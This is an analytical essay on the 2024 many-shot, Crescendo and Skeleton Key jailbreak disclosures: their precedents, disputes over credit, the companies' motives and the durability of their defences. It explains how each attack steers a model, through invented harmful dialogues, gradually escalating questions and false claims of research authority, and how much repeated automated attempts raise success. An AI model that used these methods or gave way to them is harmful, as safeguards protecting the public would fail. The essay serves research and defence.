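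Tangermann's *One Key to Rule Them All* describes a faster and more visible response. Earlier in 2024 a hacker publicly announced a "Godmode" jailbreak of ChatGPT, and OpenAI shut it down within hours. The comparison is unfair to the companies that received Microsoft's warnings, because blocking one named exploit on one's own service is much easier than making a model resist every gradual conversation. Still, because the hacker had made the problem public, outsiders could see that OpenAI had acted and could check the result by trying the exploit again.

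Ordinary software disclosure can give each vendor a place to reply, as CERT/CC does with its vendor statements. Anthropic and Microsoft instead published on their own sites, in their own words. A rival could have appeared there as having dealt with the attack only by letting a competitor announce that its model had been vulnerable.

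## Earlier versions of the techniques and who got credit

Publishing on their own sites also let Anthropic and Microsoft choose what to call the attacks and whose earlier work to mention. All three techniques had precedents. Anthropic named the closest ones in its many-shot paper and described its own contribution fairly precisely. Microsoft's researchers cited earlier multi-turn attacks in the Crescendo paper but presented Crescendo as a new class of jailbreak. In the main text of its Skeleton Key post, Microsoft mentioned only one earlier jailbreak, Crescendo.

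### Many-shot jailbreaking before the long prompts

The nearest precedent for many-shot jailbreaking dates from October 2023. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues, described an "In-Context Attack", which puts a few exchanges where a model answers harmful requests before the attacker's own question. (Zeming Wei, the first author, is not the Alexander Wei who analysed competing objectives.) The attacker can reuse the exchanges, which need not be about the same subject as the question. Many-shot jailbreaking is the same technique with a longer prompt.

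Wei and colleagues wrote that the examples "can be easily scaled up" and tested as many as 20. Three of their four main models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens, which held 10 to 15 examples. GPT-4 complied with requests from AdvBench 1% of the time when given 5 examples, 46% with 10 and 81% with 20. These figures come from a revision of the paper that cites work from April 2024, so some of them may be newer than Anthropic's results.

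The 81% that Wei and colleagues measured on GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that ordinary safety training is sufficient against the short version of the attack and fails only with long context windows. But Russinovich and colleagues averaged only 37% on GPT-4 with 100 examples. Anthropic's statement does fit Claude 2.0, which rarely complied after 16 examples.

The choice of examples probably explains much of this gap. Wei and colleagues took their examples from AdvBench, which also supplied the test requests, while Microsoft's researchers took theirs from an unrelated dataset. Anthropic had found that examples from a single unrelated category could fail completely. Different versions of GPT-4 and different judges may explain the rest.

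Anthropic also cited *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, by Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, first posted in May 2023. It describes "few-shot hacking", in which the attacker gives the model several examples with wrong labels, such as a hostile sentence marked as positive, so that it misunderstands its task. The examples don't show anyone answering a dangerous question. The paper defines "jailbreak" more broadly than Anthropic did, as any deliberate attempt to make a model depart from its developer's intentions, including getting a translation tool to translate into the wrong language. Two of the five researchers did the work while at Microsoft, a competitor of Anthropic.

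### What Anthropic added, and how exact its credit was

Anthropic said it preferred "many-shot" because "few-shot" suggests a short prompt. It claimed three additions: testing the attack at much greater length, finding the power law, and showing that training did not remove the effect. The first was a fairly obvious step once longer context windows arrived. The power law was more original, though Anthropic acknowledged earlier work behind it. Xiong and colleagues had found in 2023 that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of preceding text. Wolf and colleagues had argued the same year that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour a model is capable of.

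Wei and colleagues have a theory of their own, and it predicts a different curve. In the revised paper they treat a model as a mixture of two modes, one harmful and one safe. They then calculate how many harmful examples, k, are enough to push it almost entirely into the harmful mode:

k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Here λ is the weight of the harmful mode before the attacker adds any examples, and safety training reduces it. Δ measures how clearly each example separates the two modes, and ε is how far short of fully harmful behaviour the attacker will accept. For example, if Δ is 0.5, λ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 16 examples. If further safety training reduces λ to 0.001, the formula gives 20.

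On this theory, extra training means the attacker needs a fixed number of additional examples. Under Anthropic's power law, it multiplies the number needed, as when doubling the intercept required four times as many examples. The two formulas describe different quantities, and the earlier one rests on strong assumptions, including that previous conversation does not change what the model would answer within either mode. Even so, the theory does not predict the slower decline that Anthropic measured. The power law therefore added something new, and it gave developers a better idea of how much their training helped.

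The April version of Anthropic's paper cited Rao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues together for having "explored" few-shot jailbreaking. The conference version credited Rao and colleagues with proposing the attack and Wei and colleagues with studying it. This is generous to Rao and colleagues, whose mislabelled examples are less closely related to the attack.

Anthropic also changed its account of its most successful defence, the warning placed around the user's prompt. The April paper mentions no predecessor for it, but the conference version calls it "closely related" to 2023 work by Xie and colleagues. That work introduced Self-Reminder, one of the two academic defences that Microsoft's researchers tested against Crescendo.

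From the start, Anthropic credited Wei and colleagues with its weaker defence, which puts examples of refusals at the front of the prompt. They had already published evidence that it weakened as attacks used more harmful examples. In their tests on Vicuna, a small open model, two refusals cut the success rate of their own attack from 8% to 1% when it used one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when it used ten. Anthropic's modest reduction at 205 examples continued that trend.

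### Crescendo and the multi-turn attacks around it

The Crescendo paper proposes "a new class of multi-turn jailbreaks", meaning a new kind of jailbreak spread over several messages, not the first. Russinovich and colleagues themselves cite earlier examples. In a 2023 paper, Li and colleagues extracted private information from ChatGPT in several steps. They put invented exchanges into the conversation's history, so their method has more in common with many-shot jailbreaking than with Crescendo. Russinovich and colleagues also cite a 2023 Chinese safety benchmark by Xu and colleagues that includes two-turn jailbreaks, which contradicts their statement earlier in the Crescendo paper that "all current benchmarks focus solely on single-turn jailbreaks".

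The closest precedent for Crescendo is the Contextual Interaction Attack, one of the four rival attacks in Microsoft's tests. Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues first posted it in February 2024, about two months before Crescendo, in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*. The attacker gives a second language model three handwritten examples, and it writes a short series of questions that look harmless individually but move towards the forbidden subject. The attacker puts these to the target model, lets it answer each one, and then asks for the forbidden material.

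Cheng and colleagues also anticipated much of Microsoft's explanation. They reported from preliminary experiments that models tend to treat text they generated as safer than text a user supplies. Asking all the questions in one message without the model's answers failed, while including the answers worked well. Unrelated questions also failed. Microsoft's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their profanity experiment, where the model's previous replies accounted for most of the effect.

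The two methods differ in how they run the conversation.

| | Contextual Interaction Attack | Crescendo (automated) |
|---|---|---|
| First public | February 2024 | 2 April 2024 |
| When the attacking model writes the questions | All at once, before the conversation | One at a time, after each reply |
| Final message | The forbidden question | Usually a small request that builds on the last reply |
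| If the target refuses a question | The attack fails | The tool deletes the question and tries another wording |

Cheng and colleagues reported breaking 86% of the same kind of task on GPT-4, close to the 82% that Microsoft's researchers found when they tested the method, so Microsoft's comparison seems fair. Adapting each question to the last reply raised the average success rate by about 21 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 on Gemini Pro. Those are large improvements, but Microsoft's researchers also found that questions copied unchanged from a successful conversation with one model still worked on most tasks with another, and Cheng and colleagues had already published what is essentially a fixed list of questions.

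Crescendo is best described as a stronger, adaptive version of an attack that was already public. Calling it a "new class" is fair if that means attacks that adapt at every step without ever naming the goal, but the idea of leading a model towards a forbidden answer with harmless questions was not new. Cheng and colleagues similarly called their attack the "first multi-turn approach" to use harmless preliminary questions. Their paper first appeared before Crescendo, but that wording is in a revision that also tests Llama 3 and so postdates Crescendo.

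Chain of Attack, another multi-turn attack in the tests, may not have preceded Crescendo. Russinovich and colleagues date it only to 2024, and they cite it in a version of their paper that tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released after the preprint. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking must also have been added later, since Anthropic published that attack on the day the preprint came out. Microsoft's researchers gave credit in the final paper, but the citations don't show what they knew in April.

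Russinovich and his co-authors may well have found Crescendo before Cheng and colleagues published anything, since Russinovich remembered trying it at Christmas 2023. The Contextual Interaction Attack then appeared while he and his co-authors were apparently holding off publication. A finder who follows coordinated disclosure can lose the earlier date, because others are free to publish in the meantime. Coordinated disclosure also meant that by February the warned companies were keeping quiet about Crescendo when a closely related attack was already public.

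### Skeleton Key and the "Do Anything Now" prompts

Of the three techniques, Skeleton Key has the oldest predecessors, and its announcement gives them the least credit. Rao and colleagues trace "Do Anything Now", or DAN, to two Reddit users in 2022, whom they cite by username. They class it as "cognitive hacking", in which the user gives the model a "safe-space" or a situation that seems to justify a forbidden answer. Skeleton Key users do the same when they claim to be trained researchers in a controlled setting.

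The academics Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had also described in 2023 why such prompts work, in terms of competing objectives. One technique they studied tells the model how to begin its answer. Skeleton Key also tells the model to open with a warning, which may help for the same reason, since a model that has started to write the warning is already past the point where it would normally refuse. Microsoft did not test this explanation.

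Microsoft announced Skeleton Key as "a newly discovered type of jailbreak attack", but a few paragraphs later placed it in an attack type "known as Explicit: forced instruction-following". The second description is more accurate, because Skeleton Key was a new member of a known family. It was distinguished by its request to add to the rules and by Microsoft's claim that it worked on many companies' models. That claim is the larger contribution, though it is weakly supported.

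Security posts are warnings to customers and don't normally survey earlier research, but Microsoft did compare Skeleton Key with Crescendo, its own earlier discovery, to show what was different about it. A comparison with DAN would have been more informative, because Skeleton Key resembles DAN much more closely and readers could then have judged how new the technique was.

### What the names did

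The press adopted both Microsoft's name for the technique and its claim that it was new. Digital Trends ran the headline *A dangerous new jailbreak for AI chatbots was just discovered*, and ITPro also called it a new method. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft*, an article on the announcement, treats "skeleton key attacks" as a category and describes Microsoft's report as documenting their "rise", although Microsoft had reported its own tests and had not described a wave of attacks. The article explains the category as convincing a model that the user is a trusted authority or a researcher who needs uncensored answers, which would cover many prompts that users wrote long before June 2024. It does mention that people had developed many other ways around the guardrails.

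A company's name for a technique can easily replace older ones, which also affects credit among researchers. In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues credit Anthropic with the idea of filling a prompt with harmful examples and use Anthropic's name for it, many-shot jailbreaking. They cite neither the In-Context Attack nor few-shot hacking. They also write that many-shot jailbreaking demonstrates that a larger number of examples is necessary to jailbreak models effectively, but the results of Wei and colleagues with 10 to 20 examples complicate that conclusion. Someone who learned the subject from the Crescendo paper would think it began with Anthropic, even though Anthropic had cited the earlier work. The omission looks like an ordinary gap in a literature review.

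### Why priority is hard to settle

Jailbreaks began as tricks that users traded online, and the academic literature still covers them only partly. The term "prompt injection" first appeared in blog posts in 2022, according to Rao and colleagues, and "jailbreak" soon came to mean the same thing. Microsoft still treated a jailbreak as a direct form of prompt injection in its Skeleton Key post. A user who found a trick in 2022 may have posted it under a pseudonym, in a thread that was later deleted, without saying which models it worked on. Many others may have found it independently. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge "numerous users" who had published jailbreaks, and cite a forum post about ChatGPT's release day and a website that collected prompts, but they give only the web addresses, with no names or dates.

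Categories of jailbreak vary at least as much as their names. When Rao and colleagues compared their own classification with others, they put all eight of the DAN variants they listed from one earlier study into a single category. They placed two of the techniques of Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, poems and an instruction about writing style, in two categories each. Whether Skeleton Key is new depends partly on how narrow the categories are. It cannot be new if all prompts that give a model an excuse share one category, but it is almost automatically new if each kind of excuse has its own.

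A preprint keeps its original date after researchers revise it, so the date is less firm than it seems. The papers on the In-Context Attack, the Contextual Interaction Attack and Crescendo all added models, tests or references after they first appeared. The first posting shows when the basic idea became public, but a reader has to compare versions to find out when researchers added a particular result or claim to be first.

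Jailbreaks had no equivalent of CVE numbers in 2024, so the closest thing to a record of credit was a paper's reference list. The list shows whom the researchers chose to acknowledge, but not whether those people, or the forum users left out, thought the credit was fair. Academics published under their own names and could expect rival researchers to find and cite their papers, while forum users, who had supplied many of the ideas, could not expect to be cited.

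## Why the developers published, and how critics read it

Publishing brought Anthropic and Microsoft credit, although neither gave that as a reason. Anthropic listed its reasons in the post announcing many-shot jailbreaking, and Microsoft's researchers explained theirs in an ethical statement at the end of the Crescendo paper. A sceptic could read the same announcements as reputation management, a way for a company to show that it behaves responsibly, that its competitors have the same weakness and that it sells a remedy. An announcement can serve both the stated reasons and the company's reputation, so a fair test needs cases where the two readings predict different behaviour.

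### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking because it wanted a defence as soon as possible. Its researchers had found the attack "not trivial to deal with", and the company hoped that others would make faster progress once they knew about it. It also wanted developers and researchers to get into the habit of sharing such exploits openly. It expected someone else to find the attack soon anyway, because the attack is simple, shorter versions were already public and long context windows were attracting attention. It believed that the models of 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks" but that later ones might, so it thought this was a good time to work on jailbreaks.

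In their paper's statement on broader impacts, the researchers accepted that malicious users could easily adopt the attack, but judged that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh" the risk that the methods spread. This judgement was provisional, because few organisations yet used models in defence, healthcare or civil infrastructure, and the researchers expected that to change quickly. They also conceded that a full defence against the attack might not exist, in which case their findings could lead policymakers to press harder for responsible development.

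The argument for publishing early depends on the hope that it will lead to a defence before models can do catastrophic harm. The attack will still be public then, and without a defence, people who misuse those models will have a method that Anthropic described in 2024.

Experience elsewhere in machine learning gives some reason to doubt that telling more researchers about an attack will lead to a solution. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of work on securing models against attackers has brought slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as resisting tiny deliberate changes to an input, and that poor evaluation has often held the work back. They argue that the move to large language models has made the situation worse. But Anthropic also gave researchers a power law that offers a way to measure progress.

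The argument that others would soon have found the attack is a better excuse for publishing it than a reason to. If other researchers were about to publish the same attack, Anthropic's announcement gave defenders only a little extra time. If criminals were about to find it and keep it secret, the announcement was much more valuable. Anthropic did not say which it expected. The short versions of the attack had come from academics who published their work, which makes the first possibility more likely.

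The hope of encouraging openness is the hardest to check. Anthropic had already briefed many of the people who could act, so the public post mattered mainly as a way to inform other developers and set an example. OpenAI later became more open about its own models, but there is no evidence that Anthropic's example influenced it. In 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and six reports on troubling model behaviour from the previous six months, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Those reports cover misbehaviour by the models themselves, not jailbreaks by users.

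### Microsoft's reasons

Russinovich and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to expose weaknesses in future public systems. Developers had concentrated on jailbreaks that fit into a single message and often overlooked simpler methods that ordinary users could exploit. The researchers hoped that releasing Crescendomation would help developers evaluate the newest models, find quick fixes and improve the training of later versions.

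They had a technical argument for releasing software as well as a description. In a multi-turn attack, each question depends on the model's last reply, so a fixed list of test questions cannot fully represent the attack, and a developer needs software that reacts to the model being tested. However, questions used against one model also worked when replayed unchanged on others, which weakens this argument a little.

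The paper also recommends that designers, users and policymakers assume any current model will eventually be jailbroken, because several jailbreaks appear soon after every release. For filters, it suggests assuming that the model can already produce the harmful text, so that developers can test an output filter directly on harmful examples without first finding a jailbreak that produces them.

Microsoft argued less for publishing in its blog posts. It presented the Crescendo announcement as part of its commitment to transparency about what language models can and cannot do, and said more researchers would inevitably find and publicise ways around safeguards. In the Skeleton Key post, Microsoft gave no separate justification for publishing. It asked customers who build AI applications to consider the attack when planning their defences and to test for it with PyRIT. Security posts usually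 serve this purpose, which explains why Microsoft wrote for potential customers.

### The case for reputation management

Nobody prominent seems to have made a detailed public case against these three announcements. The argument below therefore has no known proponent, although there is plenty of support for it in the record.

Each technique came with a memorable name. Microsoft also named its automated attack, its detector (AI Watchdog) and its defence against hidden instructions (Spotlighting), and it had renamed Master Key to Skeleton Key by the time of the blog post. It said it chose the new name because of the technique's "full bypass abilities", so the name implies a claim for which Microsoft published no success rate. Journalists liked the name. Digital Trends described a "troubling" new technique, and Tangermann based a headline on the key. Defenders needed some way to refer to the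 attacks, though plain descriptions would also have worked.

Microsoft's Skeleton Key post also named seven vulnerable models from six other companies, then described how Microsoft had protected its own products. Microsoft had a reason to avoid embarrassing some of these companies, because it sold access to OpenAI's and Mistral's models through Azure, and OpenAI was a close partner. But the list gave customers a reason to use those models through Azure, where Prompt Shields was on by default.

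The recommendations are the most commercial part of the announcements. Microsoft opened the Skeleton Key post by explaining that the guardrails the attack defeats come from training done by "the AI vendor", and concluded that protection at other layers was "a critical design choice". Microsoft sells protection at those layers. Its post names Azure AI Content Safety, Azure OpenAI Service, Azure AI Studio, Defender for Cloud, Defender Threat Intelligence and Purview, and ends by describing how these products work together against many threats besides Skeleton Key. The free recommendations are PyRIT and the guidance on system messages.

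Adding a separate filter was sound advice that an independent engineer would also have given. But that engineer would have wanted to know how well Microsoft's filter worked, and a sceptic can fairly ask why Microsoft published no figure.

Microsoft and Anthropic disclosed failures on serious subjects, which mostly answers another possible criticism, that companies admit only to low-stakes ones. Microsoft tested Skeleton Key on requests about bioweapons and explosives, its researchers included a recipe for botulinum toxin among their Crescendo tasks, and Anthropic reported that Claude 2.0 had given instructions for building weapons. The criticism has some basis, since both companies chose fairly familiar illustrations, such as picking locks and making Molotov cocktails, and Microsoft stressed that its attacks exposed no other user's data. A stronger criticism is that neither company checked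 whether the answers would have worked, so they could admit that their safeguards had failed on serious subjects without having to say whether anyone could have done serious harm as a result.

Microsoft publicly released software that carries out the attacks, which was generous to researchers but also promoted a Microsoft tool. Anthropic released no code, citing commercial reasons rather than the risk of misuse.

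### Critics of jailbreak research

The critics who can be named were writing about AI policy more broadly. In November 2023, just after the UK's AI Safety Summit, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, said the policy discussion looked increasingly like "safety washing". The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using talk about safety to gain legitimacy. The piece objects to the assumptions behind the "frontier model" agenda and to the prominence the summit gave Elon Musk. It appeared five months before Anthropic's announcement, so it shows that the general suspicion already existed but does not address these disclosures.

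Rando criticised the publishing of jailbreaks in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay of April 2025 for the machine learning conference ICLR. He complained that jailbreaks had become "a new ImageNet competition", a reference to the contest in which research teams competed for the best score on a shared set of images. He wrote that most of the papers look the same and no longer teach anyone much about the security of language models. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, he advised researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He also printed a reply arguing that people judge the impact of their own work poorly and tend to think theirs is the paper worth writing. He agreed, but still thought the advice useful.

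Rando asks researchers to look for new vulnerabilities. The judgements here apply that standard to the three announcements, but they are not his own. Many-shot jailbreaking meets it best, because Anthropic showed that a popular product improvement had created a weakness and that the usual training did not remove it. Crescendo had a close predecessor, but the researchers' experiments on why it works added to what defenders knew. The Skeleton Key post contains little that helps explain the weakness, apart from the observation about GPT-4's system message.

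### Whether safety belongs to the model

A separate objection is that a list of vulnerable models misleads readers even when every entry is correct. It draws on *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published on 12 March 2024. The essay came out three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so it cannot be a reply to any of the three announcements.

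Narayanan and Kapoor start from the fact that a model sees only the request. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary message asking someone to open a link, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a user can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research that found true but misleading information far more influential than false information, by a factor of 50 for vaccine hesitancy. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, must lie outside the model, where attackers use its output.

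This argument concerns misuse that needs no jailbreak, and Narayanan and Kapoor call jailbreaks "potentially fixable". They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. The Crescendo researchers had got ChatGPT to produce copyrighted quotations, so at least one of their results falls under these exceptions.

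Cullen (2024) replied in May, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that training and testing models is not useless. The practical disagreement is about how often the model has enough information to decide. Someone who asks for a toxin recipe has told the model a good deal, but Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this kind of information is already online and that a would-be bioterrorist's harder problems are getting materials, growing the pathogen safely and spreading it.

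Their argument has some force when applied to the disclosures. In the manual Crescendo tests, some of Gemini's answers set off a filter in the consumer service but not through the API, so whether Gemini was "safe" on those tasks depended on where someone used it. The Crescendo researchers marked these cases, but readers can't tell from the unexplained labels in Microsoft's Skeleton Key list which safeguards were active. A developer that publishes a list of vulnerable models should therefore describe the system in which it tested each one.

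Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that third parties with suitable incentives lead the testing of AI systems. They expect developers to be good at finding flaws they can fix, since fixing them avoids bad press. They expect much less when a test might show that a model is useful for serious crime in a way the developer can't fix, because the developer would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous model. This may help explain why both companies measured whether models answered, rather than how much the answers would help an attacker.

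Microsoft was in a sense a third party, because it tested models other companies had made. But it competed with some of those companies, so it had little reason to soften its findings and some reason to exaggerate them. Anthropic had the opposite incentive when it tested Claude, which makes the poor results it reported for Claude 2.0 easier to trust.

### Whether publication helped attackers

The announcements gave potential attackers usable methods. Microsoft's Skeleton Key post includes a picture of a successful attack, and Tangermann's article for Futurism quoted from it, so the example reached people who do not read security blogs. PyRIT already included the attack on the day of the announcement.

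How much publication helped attackers depends on what they could already do. All three techniques had public predecessors. On each of the five models tested with Crescendomation, the fastest successful run on at least one misinformation task needed only a single question. Publishing Crescendo gave attackers very little help in such cases. On the toxin task, the fastest successful run took at least three questions on four of the models and five on Claude 3 Opus. These figures are for the fastest of ten runs, so a typical attempt would have taken longer.

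The tool helps an attacker most when the model refuses. In another experiment, the researchers attacked GPT-4 while letting the tool delete and reword 0, 5 or 10 refused questions. The election task succeeded every time even with no rewording, but a white nationalist manifesto was difficult to obtain without it. Extra rounds of conversation only partly made up for the lack of rewording. Persistence therefore matters for the harder requests, and software can keep retrying for longer than people do.

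The researchers' claim that Crescendo's harmless-looking messages make it harder to detect and defend against "even after being discovered" counts against publishing. If that is right, publishing the method hurts attackers less and helps defenders less than publishing an ordinary jailbreak would. Microsoft's conversation-wide filter reduces this concern if it works as well as the company claimed.

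*Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the announcement as an "AI Hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but none had been reported. The entry's AI-generated summary names Google DeepMind among the affected companies, although Anthropic had mentioned it only as a company that had introduced long context windows.

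The absence of reported harm is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone who gets a dangerous answer in private has no reason to announce it. It is better to ask, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, how much risk a technology adds to what people can already do. By that measure, the 2024 announcements probably added little risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the security community has generally concluded it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. This supports the release of PyRIT, even though the two are sceptical of relying on safeguards inside a model.

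The benefit to defenders varied. Anthropic published measurements and failed fixes, which help developers but are almost useless to someone who wants one harmful answer. Crescendomation helps both groups, but developers more. The Skeleton Key post gave defenders and attackers the same description of the method, and also gave defenders advice on filters. This announcement is therefore the hardest to justify by its benefit to defenders.

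### Comparing the two readings with the record

Evidence favours one reading over the other only if it is more likely under that reading. Suppose, for illustration, that a company seeking a fix would warn its rivals 95% of the time, and that a company seeking good publicity would do so 80% of the time because warnings take little effort and look responsible. For someone who started out undecided, a warning should then shift the odds to only about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the first motive. If the chances of publishing failed fixes were 60% and 15%, learning that a company had published them would shift even odds to 4 to 1. The table compares what each reading predicts with what the companies did.

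| Behaviour | If the main aim was a fix | If the main aim was reputation | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals first | Likely | Also likely | Both say they did |
| Testing their own models | Own models appear in the results | Own models are missing | Anthropic ran most tests on Claude 2.0; neither Microsoft list has a Microsoft-trained model, though Microsoft updated Copilot |
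| Reporting their own failed fixes | Likely | Unlikely | Anthropic did; Microsoft reported none |
| Measuring the fixes in use | Before-and-after figures | General assurances | Anthropic gave figures for test defences only; Microsoft gave none |
| Letting others check | Full methods and results | A headline and an example | Many-shot and Crescendo went through peer review; Skeleton Key had no paper |
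| Admitting serious harms | Likely | Only mild examples | Tests included weapons, toxins and bioweapons |
| Recommending remedies | Ones that anybody can use | The company's own products | Anthropic described text that anyone could copy; Microsoft mostly recommended Azure services, and released PyRIT free |

The effort behind the warnings may be better evidence of motive than the warnings themselves. Russinovich and his co-authors wrote that they confirmed the companies had received their reports, in some cases by contacting several people at one company, and that they offered to help with fixes. A company that wanted only to be able to say it had warned its rivals could have sent one email. But the researchers are describing their own conduct, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

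Anthropic's failed fixes are the best evidence for the disclosure reading. Most of a section of its paper covers training methods that did not work, and the company repeated the result in its blog post, where journalists would see it. Candour can also be good publicity, especially for a company that built its reputation on safety. The failed methods were standard across the industry, so the result did not make Claude look worse than its competitors. Even so, a company that cared only about appearances could have published the fall from 61% to 2% and left out the failures.

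Anthropic's use of Claude 2.0 is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. The company had a practical reason to choose its own model, which it could test more easily and thoroughly than anyone else's. By the time of the announcement it had released Claude 3, and it published no success rates for the new models. Customers learned in detail about the weaknesses of a model that Anthropic had already replaced. The timing may only reflect how long training and testing take, but it limited the harm that openness could do to Anthropic.

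The absence of Microsoft's own models from the published results is the best evidence for the view that the developers published to improve their reputations, though there is an innocent explanation. Microsoft had built its main chat product on OpenAI's GPT-4, so results for OpenAI's models gave readers some indication of Microsoft's own exposure. The Crescendo paper also listed Microsoft among the affected organisations. But neither of Microsoft's posts said how often the attacks worked on Copilot before the company updated it. Microsoft must have had some reason to think the update was needed. Publishing the result would have taken little effort, and it would have been the most relevant fact for many of its customers.

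Many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo both went through peer review, the former for the main conference track at NeurIPS. This favours the disclosure reading, because a company that wants only headlines can stop at a blog post. Researchers also have a motive that neither reading covers. They build careers on published papers, and a new attack with a name is easier to publish than a modest improvement to a filter. Rando makes a similar complaint about the field, and the motive also applies to university researchers who have no product to protect.

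Mixed motives fit most of these facts. Several teams have a say in such an announcement, and one post can give the researchers credit, the security team a warning to send to customers and the sales team a reason to mention the company's filters. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, these aims reinforce each other as long as the company can fix what it finds. They conflict when it has to report something it cannot fix or something that makes its product look bad. Anthropic reported in both its post and its paper that training had failed. Microsoft recommended Azure's content filter in its Crescendo post but did not mention the gap in the filter's coverage of misinformation, which its own researchers had reported in their paper.

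## Whether the announced mitigations lasted

Anthropic and Microsoft both announced defences along with their attacks, but neither published a success rate for the defences they deployed to customers. Later evidence comes mostly from researchers who built comparable defences and attacked them. A defence can stop the published version of an attack but fail against a variant. A defence that stops both on one model may fail on the developer's next model.

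### Why a low success rate is not a fix

The best figure in any of the three announcements was the fall from 61% to 2% that Anthropic measured when it placed a warning around many-shot prompts. If every attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

The chance of at least one success comes to 51% for 35 attempts, 87% for 100 and 99% for 228. An attacker who wants one harmful answer needs only one success, and software can make the attempts.

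This calculation assumes that repeated attempts are independent, and they may not be. Anthropic's 2% was apparently about five successes on 256 different questions, with one attempt at each. Perhaps every question had a 2% chance on each attempt, in which case retrying would help as much as the formula predicts. Or perhaps about five questions would work every time and the rest never would, in which case retrying would be useless on nearly all of them. A single attempt per question can't distinguish these two cases.

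Microsoft's tests of many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4 suggest that retrying helped, but that some tasks were much harder to break than others. The attack succeeded on 37% of runs, and ten runs more than doubled that share, breaking 86% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally easy, ten independent runs would have broken about 99% of them.

The sample was also small. Five successes in 256 are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.6% to 4.5%, which would give an attacker a 45% to 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, a developer would need a rate of about 1 in 2,000, and showing this would take around 6,000 attempts without a success. A developer can also limit attempts, for example by suspending accounts that keep trying, but not when people run the model on their own computers.

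### Many-shot jailbreaking and a better kind of training

Anthropic had found that further training only delayed its many-shot attack. A year later, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, a co-author of Anthropic's paper, reached a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

The first defence was input sanitisation. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. A company that hosts a model can strip these tokens from user input, so that invented dialogues no longer look like real conversation history and the attacker has to improvise labels.

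The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 dialogues, each ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these used the standard markers and half used improvised labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included so that the model could still chat and learn from examples.

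They then attacked the model with the longest prompts that fitted reliably, which had 48 dialogues for three of the test sets and 28 for the other. For each case, the table gives the percentage of replies to 100 attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of their two AI judges, rated inappropriate.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitised input | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
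| Harmful questions, second source | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insults, same source as the training data | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

Fine-tuning did well even on the two question sets from sources outside the training data. On the first set, the rate after fine-tuning was 2%, the same as with no invented dialogues, so the attack had no detectable effect. Sanitisation alone failed badly on insults, but the size of the failure is uncertain because one judge put it at 73% and the other, GPT-4 Turbo, at 54%.

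The study gives much weaker evidence about long prompts, where Anthropic's training had failed. Anthropic had at least tested prompts three times as long as those it trained on. For harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 dialogues and tested on prompts with 48, so they estimated the effect of longer prompts by extrapolating. After fine-tuning, with or without sanitised input, additional dialogues no longer made an inappropriate answer more likely on three of the four sets. They still did on the harmful questions from the training source, and there Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would start again at around 256 dialogues, or 32,000 tokens.

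They described the projected length as about four times the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens. However, Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of that length would fit in the released model, and the attack might work again for anyone running it. They suggested that training on longer attacks might solve the problem.

Ackerman and Panickssery attributed their success to the improvised labels in the training data. Without those examples, they wrote, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspected that sanitisation worked partly because the model was small and may not have recognised text with improvised labels as a conversation. A larger model probably would, so this protection may weaken as models improve. Anthropic had similarly found that its larger models learned faster from the examples in a prompt.

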